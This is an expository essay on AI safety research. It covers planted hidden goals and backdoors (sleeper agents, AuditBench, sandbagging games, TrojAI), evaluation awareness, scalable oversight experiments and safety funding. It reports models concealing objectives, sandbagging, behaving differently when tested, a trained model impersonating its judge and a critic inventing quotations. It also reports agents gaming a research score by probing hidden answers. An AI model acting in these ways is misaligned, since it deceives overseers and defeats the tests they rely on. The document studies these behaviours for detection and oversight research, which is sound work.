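A planted-goal model is one that researchers train to have a known hidden goal or flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Using linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the numbers inside a model as it works, they could usually recover the right answer even while the model was giving the wrong one. The researchers could check this because they knew the right answers, unlike the owner of the diamond.

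A 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues introduced "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the text. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training on deliberately provocative examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they only looked safer. Smith and colleagues question whether these models deceive anyone strategically, since they may just respond to a cue, as the Alice model does. Even so, the result shows that a model can pass its safety tests while still having a known flaw.

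In March 2025 Anthropic published an audit of a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams that searched for the objective, without knowing what it was, found it. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't search for it again.

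### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench gets round this by using an AI agent as the auditor and giving it many models to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

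At first, many of the models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

The auditor, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, can chat with a model and sometimes has one extra tool. At the end, it submits ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour, and it succeeds if another AI system judges that any of them is a match. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

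| Extra tool for the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model has the target continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

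Adjusting models towards honesty made things worse because they often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained for, so the auditor followed false leads. Tools for looking inside a model helped on some targets but never did as well as the best of the other tools. Auditors also left good tools unused. When they had to write their own pieces of raw text for a tool, they never tried it in two thirds of the runs.

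The auditor's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted a behaviour as on the tool it used. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the milder protection against confessing. On models trained with conversations and the stronger protection, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having the model continue raw text worked especially well on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because the task resembles what those models had learned from. Testing this tool only on those models would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

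All 56 models contain something hidden, so an auditor is not penalized for suspecting every model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also uses the fictional PRISM-4, but its automated auditor is allowed to answer that a model has no hidden quirk. The auditor is still instructed to commit to an answer when the evidence is weak.

Hidden-goal research now has much of what made robustness research productive, including free models, an automatic score and a baseline to beat. When Ren and colleagues studied safety benchmarks in 2024, they left out planted backdoors because no established benchmark existed. A doctoral student starting today could download the 56 models and have a result within a few months. Work on hidden goals can therefore produce papers quickly, contrary to what the critics suggest, though somebody first had to build the models. Companies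 and government bodies did much of that work, and they don't need a grant panel's approval to continue.

### A game the auditors lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors can recognize a model with no hidden behavior, which AuditBench does not test. The study looked at sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, as it might to hide a dangerous ability. Sandbagging isn't quite the same as having a hidden goal, but detecting it raises similar difficulties.

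One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The investigators, a second team of three or four people, had to decide which models were sandbagging.

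After 160 person-hours, the investigators had correctly classified one of the five models. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three honest ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, and ended with two correct, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

Further training on a single worked example of a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer could still use this method to find out what a model can do without determining whether it was sandbagging.

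Taylor and colleagues don't give a detection rate, because ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of investigators are too few to estimate one. The opposing team also designed its models' flaws to escape notice. A flaw that arose by accident might be easier to find, or harder if the model could adapt to the investigation.

### IARPA's sealed tests

The largest set of planted flaws came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. A trojan is a planted response to a trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally except when an image contains a certain sticker, and then label any object with the sticker as harmless.

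The programme produced 19,264 models, about half with trojans. Contractors could study some of them, but the scores that counted came from models they never saw. Contractors sent their detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on machines with no internet connection. In many rounds, the evaluators also withheld another set of models. This was DARPA's common task method with secret test data, which, as Hardt observed, machine-learning researchers usually do without.

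The two most successful approaches were looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and trying to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that would set off the bad behaviour. The second held up better as models grew. Teams had to rework their methods whenever the programme moved to a new type of AI, such as from images to language.

Even with sealed tests, detectors fit too closely to the details of each round. Reese and colleagues report one check on this for language models. The official test used trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors separated the infected models from the clean ones perfectly. When the evaluators then tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. The same check in an earlier round, on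 models that answer questions about a text, had found only a small drop.

The evaluators also trained linear probes to recognise when a trojan was active. For each layer of a model, they averaged its internal numbers over inputs that set off the trojan and over inputs that didn't, and took the difference:

d = mean(active) − mean(inactive)

The probe's score for a new input is the dot product of d with that input's internal numbers, and a high score suggests an active trojan. The researchers rated the probes by the chance that an input with an active trojan scores higher than one without, where 50% is guessing. At the best layer, this averaged 99.8% when the model had learned to give its planted response immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. As in AuditBench, success depended heavily on a choice made during planting. The probes also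 needed examples of the trigger at work, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

False alarms were a persistent problem, but some revealed weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model can learn, for instance, that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker could exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one. This is some of the best evidence that practice on planted flaws can help people find real ones. But a mistaken association between cows and grass isn't a goal, and the model doesn't hide it.

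Only 194 of the 19,264 models came from the rounds on large language models. Reese and colleagues consider these models an unsolved security problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. TrojAI shows that a funder can support difficult detection work for years when it pays for the test as well as the research, but it doesn't show that the same arrangement would work for goals nobody planted.

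### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever it suspects a test, and an auditor would then miss the goal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose after they trained models not to scheme. That makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The same doubt applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's test results.

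Researchers typically measure a model's ability to spot tests by showing it records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which are which. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 11.25% of the variance in such measurements came from which model had written the records of ordinary use. Changing that model could reorder the rankings. A question that worked well with one model could also leave another close to guessing. Unless researchers keep the test materials the same, an apparent rise in this ability between two generations of models may therefore come partly from the materials.

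A model may also recognise a test and still answer as it would have otherwise. A model that notices the test, says nothing and changes its behaviour is more worrying. Researchers have begun to build this behaviour into models too, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Most AuditBench models are easier to catch because, although they were trained not to confess, they weren't trained to behave better when examined.

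### What a 94% detection rate covers

Suppose a laboratory plants a hidden goal in each of 50 models and a new method finds 47 of the goals. Its detection rate for planted goals is 94% in this sample, and the true rate is probably between about 83% and 99%. Testing another 1,000 models with planted goals would narrow that range, but the method's detection rate for goals that arose in ordinary training would still be unknown.

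This matters most when the method finds nothing. Suppose that before the test, people put the chance that a new model has a hidden goal at 10%, and that the method wrongly accuses 10% of clean models. If the method then clears the model, the remaining chance of a hidden goal depends on the unknown rate:

| Detection rate for goals that nobody planted | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
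|---|---|
| 94% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the top row, the clean result is evidence that the model has no hidden goal. In the bottom row, the method flags models with and without hidden goals equally often, so the clean result provides no evidence either way. A company could report the same 94% in both cases. The starting figure of 10% is also a guess, because nobody has enough confirmed cases to estimate it.

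### Whether planted goals are too easy

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the strongest reason to distrust planted goals. They compared each of 33 models that had extra training on a narrow subject with its version from before that training. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the old model's internal numbers from the new model's and averaged the differences over 10,000 unrelated texts.

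The averages revealed what a model had been trained on. When the researchers added one of them back into a model trained to express a love of cats, and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with cat coffee. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of a model's training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

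These traces probably come from training on thousands of examples that all share one theme. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so a goal that emerged from it might leave no such traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training removed most of the traces, which suggests a way to make better test models. But it sometimes stopped the model from learning what the researchers wanted to plant. Minder and colleagues say they can't rule out other remaining artefacts.

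Another difficulty, raised by Smith and colleagues, is checking that a model trained to believe something false and then to lie about it actually holds the belief. This gets harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief. One partial solution is to plant beliefs that also affect the model's behavior. For example, a model might never admit which sex it thinks a user is, but still adjust its advice accordingly.

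Those who see planted goals as a breakthrough can point to the failures they exposed in detection methods. Before the British game, an investigator might have trusted the methods that wrongly flagged three models that weren't sandbagging. AuditBench showed that a tool can produce good clues without helping the auditor. Both findings would have been hard to reach through thought experiments alone. Planted goals also aren't always easier to detect than goals that arise on their own, since people trying to defeat detection built the hardest AuditBench models and the sandbagging models in the British game.

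Researchers can now study part of the problem experimentally by planting goals in models. They can compare tools for uncovering behaviour that a model does not disclose, and discard those that fail. The scores don't yet justify claims about goals that nobody planted, because success depends so heavily on how the goal was planted. If a detector fails when the same flaw is planted differently, there is little reason to trust it on flaws that arise without being planted.

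To get better evidence, researchers could start by developing a detector on models whose hidden goals were planted with one method, then testing it without adjustment on models made with several other methods, including some whose training mixed in plenty of unrelated text. A fall in the detection rate from 94% to 30% would mean that the original score mostly reflected artefacts of the first planting method, while a rate that stayed near 94% would reduce that concern.

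A stronger test would use flaws that arose by accident. Companies keep earlier versions of their models, and their engineers sometimes discover months later that a version had been tampering with its own tests or misreporting its work. A company could give auditors that version and a repaired one without saying which was which. After a few dozen such cases, researchers could see whether the methods that do best on planted goals also do best on natural flaws. Planted goals are a reasonable substitute if they do, but if the two rankings have little in common, the field has been solving an easier problem than detecting natural flaws.

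Even this test would include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so it would miss any goal that stayed hidden from everyone. It would also depend on companies sharing their flawed models, which they would be reluctant to do. GPT-6.1 Astra would make a good trial case, since OpenAI already knows what was wrong with it.

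## Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

When researchers plant a hidden goal in a model, they know what a detection method should find. Scalable oversight is harder to test because it is meant for tasks whose answers supervisors can't reliably grade. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the basic obstacles to scalable oversight.

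Every experiment therefore uses a stand-in task with known answers. Researchers hide the answers from the supervisor, then use them to score the result.

| Stand-in | Supervisor | Supervised system | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | People without expertise | A model that knows more than they do | Experts |
| Debate | A person or a weaker model | Two stronger models that argue | An answer key |
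| Weak-to-strong training | A small model | A larger model | An answer key |

In all three, someone knows more than the supervised system, or at least has the answers. That won't be true of a system that outperforms every expert.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experiment with a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

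Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, the reading test whose scores track general capability. For the QuALITY questions, participants had five minutes with a story that takes at least fifteen to read.

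| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone, which suggested that researchers could study oversight with the models they had. But the experiment was easier than the real problem because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants on each task for scoring too high without help. This was necessary to keep the model "sandwiched", but it may have removed people the model would not have helped.

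The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Bowman and colleagues don't think the method is good enough for high-stakes use.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 while at OpenAI. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. In their first demonstration, a judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It got 59% right with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

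Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate, but those experiments made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would then score 50%. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from how the experiments assigned answers to the consultant.

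The early results also depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer QuALITY questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a story that the judges couldn't read in full, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

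Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The gains shrank, and judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. So the judges in the earlier experiments may have benefited mostly from hearing quotations from a story they hadn't read. That help is useful, but it differs from help with checking reasoning that is too hard for the judge.

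### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed people from the experiment altogether. The team, at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

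PGR = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

The large student model may be able to outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do.

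How well this worked varied by task. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students trained by the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10%. This last task is the closest to how companies align chatbots today, so its result is probably the most relevant.

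When the gap between the models was large, students that trained for too long also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but researchers can't identify that point without the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues point out that their set-up works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so "feedback loops are fast". They also published their code. The reference list of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes at least 16 other papers with "weak-to-strong" in their titles, on subjects from image recognition to pure theory. Many researchers were willing to work on part of a hard problem once that part had a formula and a baseline.

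### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

A supervisor who can handle a slightly better system may fail with a much better one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how quickly the chance of success falls. They set up four games between an overseer and an AI system trying to get past it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

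p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues studied how a model's rating in each game rose with its general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard. They then considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 73% chance overall.

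With the best number of stages, they estimated these chances of overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a planted flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest score, 51.7%, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues note, while random players almost never win the other games. Measured from that 50% baseline, debate achieves (51.7 − 50)/(100 − 50), or about 3%, of the possible improvement. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters became no harder to judge. In the code game, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability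 than overseers did.

Such figures are hard to compare across methods, partly because each team builds its own test. *A benchmark for scalable oversight protocols* (2025), by Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, offers a shared one. It scores each method by how much better an AI system does under that method when it tells the truth than when it deceives. The benchmark still needs a stand-in, because someone has to know the truth.

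### Newer models and a larger human trial

Tests on recent models show that debate helps under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most earlier studies, no model had to defend a position it had judged false. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and had no clear effect in the other two.

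Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. They treat this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique might be enough and take less computation, which is convenient for anyone who wants to use the method now. The result is less reassuring for the original proposal, in which much of the benefit was supposed to come from the exchange between debaters.

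These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker model acted as judge and rewarded the solutions it rated correct. The model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

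Adding a critic that tried to show the solution was wrong kept the judge's verdicts much more reliable. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The paper reports this as a 45% recovery of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

Debate improved on the baseline by about two percentage points. The team also measured the gap from the baseline, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor's own score. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own, so under Burns's definition debate would recover 76% of the gap and the baseline 56%. A funder comparing two papers by their performance gap recovered (PGR) would need to check which starting point each paper used.

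Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak with debate, while in the baseline it fell as training went on. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every time by writing at great length until the researchers limited how much it could write, and it invented quotations when they weakened the judge. They expect this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters.

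In the latest large test with people, debate helped human judges more than AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar science and technology. Its five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

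With two options, people who guessed would average 50%. Each experiment had roughly a hundred people, so luck could move a score by about ten points. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but a score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the score to 65.3%.

None of these supervision methods appears to be in routine use at the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

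### From 0.97 to half a point

The clearest example of a proxy score failing to carry over comes from weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that preceded the company's study of ten alignment failures. Nine Claude agents tried to raise PGR for a pair of small models on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

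The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. The team tried another top method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it used the larger model's knowledge too crudely, so a better attempt might still succeed.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could find a hidden answer by changing its prediction for one question and checking whether the score went up. On coding problems, some agents simply ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor irrelevant. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to cheat, but none of them had predicted these tricks. They now think the main difficulty in alignment research is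 designing good tests, since AI systems can do much of the rest.

### What a failed experiment can rule out

Sceptics of this research say that a good score on a stand-in is weak evidence about systems that no person can check. Its defenders can reply that researchers can at least use the experiments to identify bad methods, because a method that fails on problems with known answers is unlikely to work on problems without them.

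Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment is easier than the real problem, and both support this reply. Their large models were trained on plenty of text written by competent people, so the knowledge they needed was probably easy to draw out. The models also had little training in imitating a small model's errors, whereas a superhuman system would probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor wants to hear. The 10% recovery on the ChatGPT data is therefore a warning about relying on human ratings, while the 80% on language tasks is much less reassuring.

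The debate experiments show how a method can be rejected too early, since results improved a year after the short debates of 2022. Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, so the method may have seemed to fail because of the models of the time. In the DeepMind experiment, whether training worked depended on a word limit. A failed test is evidence against one version of a method used with particular models, and a funder should want to know why it failed before dropping the whole approach.

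The defenders are right, then, but researchers can reject fewer methods this way than it first seems. Rejecting a method is safest when it fails for a reason that will get worse as systems improve. For example, a model may learn to impersonate its judge, and a more capable model would presumably do this better.

### Proofs about debate

Theorists can reason about debaters of any ability, including ones that don't exist yet. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed forms of debate in which an honest debater with modest computing power can win, even against a dishonest one with far more. The judge has to make only a few decisions, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a step that a person can check.

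This leaves a gap, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a claim into 20 steps so that one is false but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that one of the steps is wrong but has to pick one to challenge. A random choice finds the false step one time in 20. Otherwise, the judge sees the dishonest debater defend a true statement.

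*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the second debater's job from finding the false step to estimating how likely each step is to be true. In this example, it could assign 95% to every step, which casts doubt on the whole argument. The first debater can't show that any one estimate is wrong, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

The proof assumes that small errors in those estimates don't change the final answer much. Some arguments may not meet this condition, and experiments on current models can't establish whether a superhuman system's arguments would. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) add that dishonest debaters could win if the judge makes systematic errors. The theory therefore applies to superhuman systems only if its assumptions hold, and the experiments test weaker systems.

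### Conference acceptances

If machine learning rewarded only experiments, theoretical papers on oversight ought to have trouble at the big conferences. Five well-known papers from the period give little sign of it. (The second theoretical paper, by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, analyses when weak-to-strong training works.)

| Paper | Type | Preprint | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues on debate | Theory | November 2023 | ICML, July 2024 |
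| Burns and colleagues | Experiment | December 2023 | ICML, July 2024 |
| Khan and colleagues | Experiment | February 2024 | ICML, July 2024 |
| Lang and colleagues | Theory | May 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Experiment | July 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |

All five took between five and eight months. The table leaves out papers that the conferences rejected, so it can't show whether theory is harder to publish on average. It also lacks two of the most influential papers in the area, the original debate proposal and the sandwiching experiment, which researchers writing in 2026 still cite as preprints. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote them and could do without a conference publication.

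The larger difference is in how long the work takes before there is anything to submit. Wen and colleagues chose models small enough for each training run to finish in under two hours. By contrast, five years passed between Barnes's description of obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator paper. A three-year grant awarded in 2020 to solve that problem would have ended two years before the answer appeared.

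After one year, a funder could check an experimental team's work by running its code on models and data the team had never seen. A theory team might have a proof, which another mathematician can check more conclusively than anyone can check a benchmark score, or a counterexample showing that a proposed method fails. But it may well have neither, and then the funder can judge only the team's notes and explanations.

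Public funders support both kinds of work. NSF supported the scaling-law study, partly through an institute for AI and physics, and the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million Alignment Project includes mathematics and learning theory among its subjects.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for these problems in December 2023, the same month Burns and colleagues published their paper. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

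OpenAI's grant programme avoided several of the pressures described in earlier sections. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, so a researcher with no papers on the subject could compete. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline, while NSF aims to decide within six months. The programme also named difficult subjects, including scalable oversight and the inner workings of models.

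It also favoured tractable work within those subjects. The announcement mentioned "lots of low-hanging fruit" and listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its interests. Five of the people it credits had also written the weak-to-strong paper. They had good reason to want outsiders to test their idea, but applicants could easily see which kind of proposal would interest them. A student with one year of funding could download the code and start measuring PGR in the first week, whereas choosing obfuscated arguments would have been much riskier.

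It is hard to trace what the money produced. The announcement came before the awards, so it doesn't list recipients, and there doesn't seem to be a public list that matches grants to papers. Researchers usually thank their funders in print, so someone could assemble a partial list by searching for the programme's name. That list would leave out every project that ended without a paper, and those are the ones needed to tell whether OpenAI had paid for slow, uncertain work or mostly for quick experiments.

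OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants and too early for most recipients to have results. The grant announcement didn't mention renewals. A recipient with a promising idea but no result after a year would probably have needed another funder, which might well have asked for a list of publications.

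## What safety funders have paid for

Nobody can easily trace what OpenAI's grants funded, but NSF publishes a summary of every project it funds. In 2023 it opened an AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy, a large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Good Ventures, the foundation's main donor. The awards lean towards problems that give quick, checkable results, as the critics would expect, but much of this comes from NSF's instructions to applicants rather than from publication metrics.

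### What NSF asked for

In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned to spend $20 million on about 18 awards over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF's partners could watch the review and read the projects' yearly reports, but NSF alone chose the winners.

A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a program that reads medical scans. According to the call's first paragraph, safety requires making these systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". Interpretability appears only after that paragraph, as something that safety may need "in some instances".

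NSF's call for proposals also allowed work on the harder problems. Its examples of bad behaviour include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers fear. It also asked for ways to find behaviour that external testing would miss. A team looking for hidden goals could have quoted both passages in its proposal.

More surprisingly, NSF refused to fund research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most of the work on altered pictures and jailbreaks described earlier. It also refused projects that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks. This second exclusion is a rule against safetywashing, and NSF wrote it the year before Ren and colleagues published their study of the practice. NSF also warned that a fixed set of test questions gives only limited assurance about a system that will face conditions nobody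 has seen before. NSF did not ask for benchmark scores, so something else drew applicants towards tractable work.

The requirements for every proposal had a stronger influence. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, provide a way to determine how safe the system was by that definition, and plan a rigorous test. NSF returned unread any proposal that left out a required section. The larger projects also had to include an experiment on a real system.

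A team studying hidden goals could meet these demands by using models in which goals have been deliberately planted. It could define safety as the absence of a certain kind of planted goal and test its method on models from another laboratory. Guaranteeing anything about goals that nobody planted would be much harder. A robotics team, by contrast, could guarantee that its robot would stay within a marked area as long as the wind was below a certain speed, and then test this outdoors.

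So NSF favoured problems with checkable answers, even though it didn't count papers. It had good reason to, because a safety guarantee that nobody can test is of little use to the people who rely on it. But a problem can be important before anyone can state it precisely, and few such problems could qualify under this call.

### The first 11 projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, giving 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. The table sorts the projects by main problem, using the short summaries NSF published with the announcement. Several projects could go in more than one row.

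| Main problem | Projects | Teams led from |
|---|---|---|
| Staying safe in unfamiliar conditions, including spotting them | 5 | Wisconsin, Princeton, Virginia Tech, Illinois, Pennsylvania |
| Learning by trial and error within safety limits | 2 | Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Stress-testing or formally verifying autonomous systems | 2 | Virginia, Nebraska |
| Keeping generative AI within set limits | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |
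| Detecting hidden goals | 0 | – |
| Scalable oversight | 0 | – |

The Harvard project comes closest to filling the missing rows. Its title refers to "Near and Long Term" safety, and the team planned mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended. A generous reader could call that alignment research. The UCLA project's listed benefits include preventing bias and aligning systems with human values, but its method is to verify and enforce constraints on what a model generates. No project is mainly about fairness, so this portfolio supports the critics' complaint about robustness but not about fairness.

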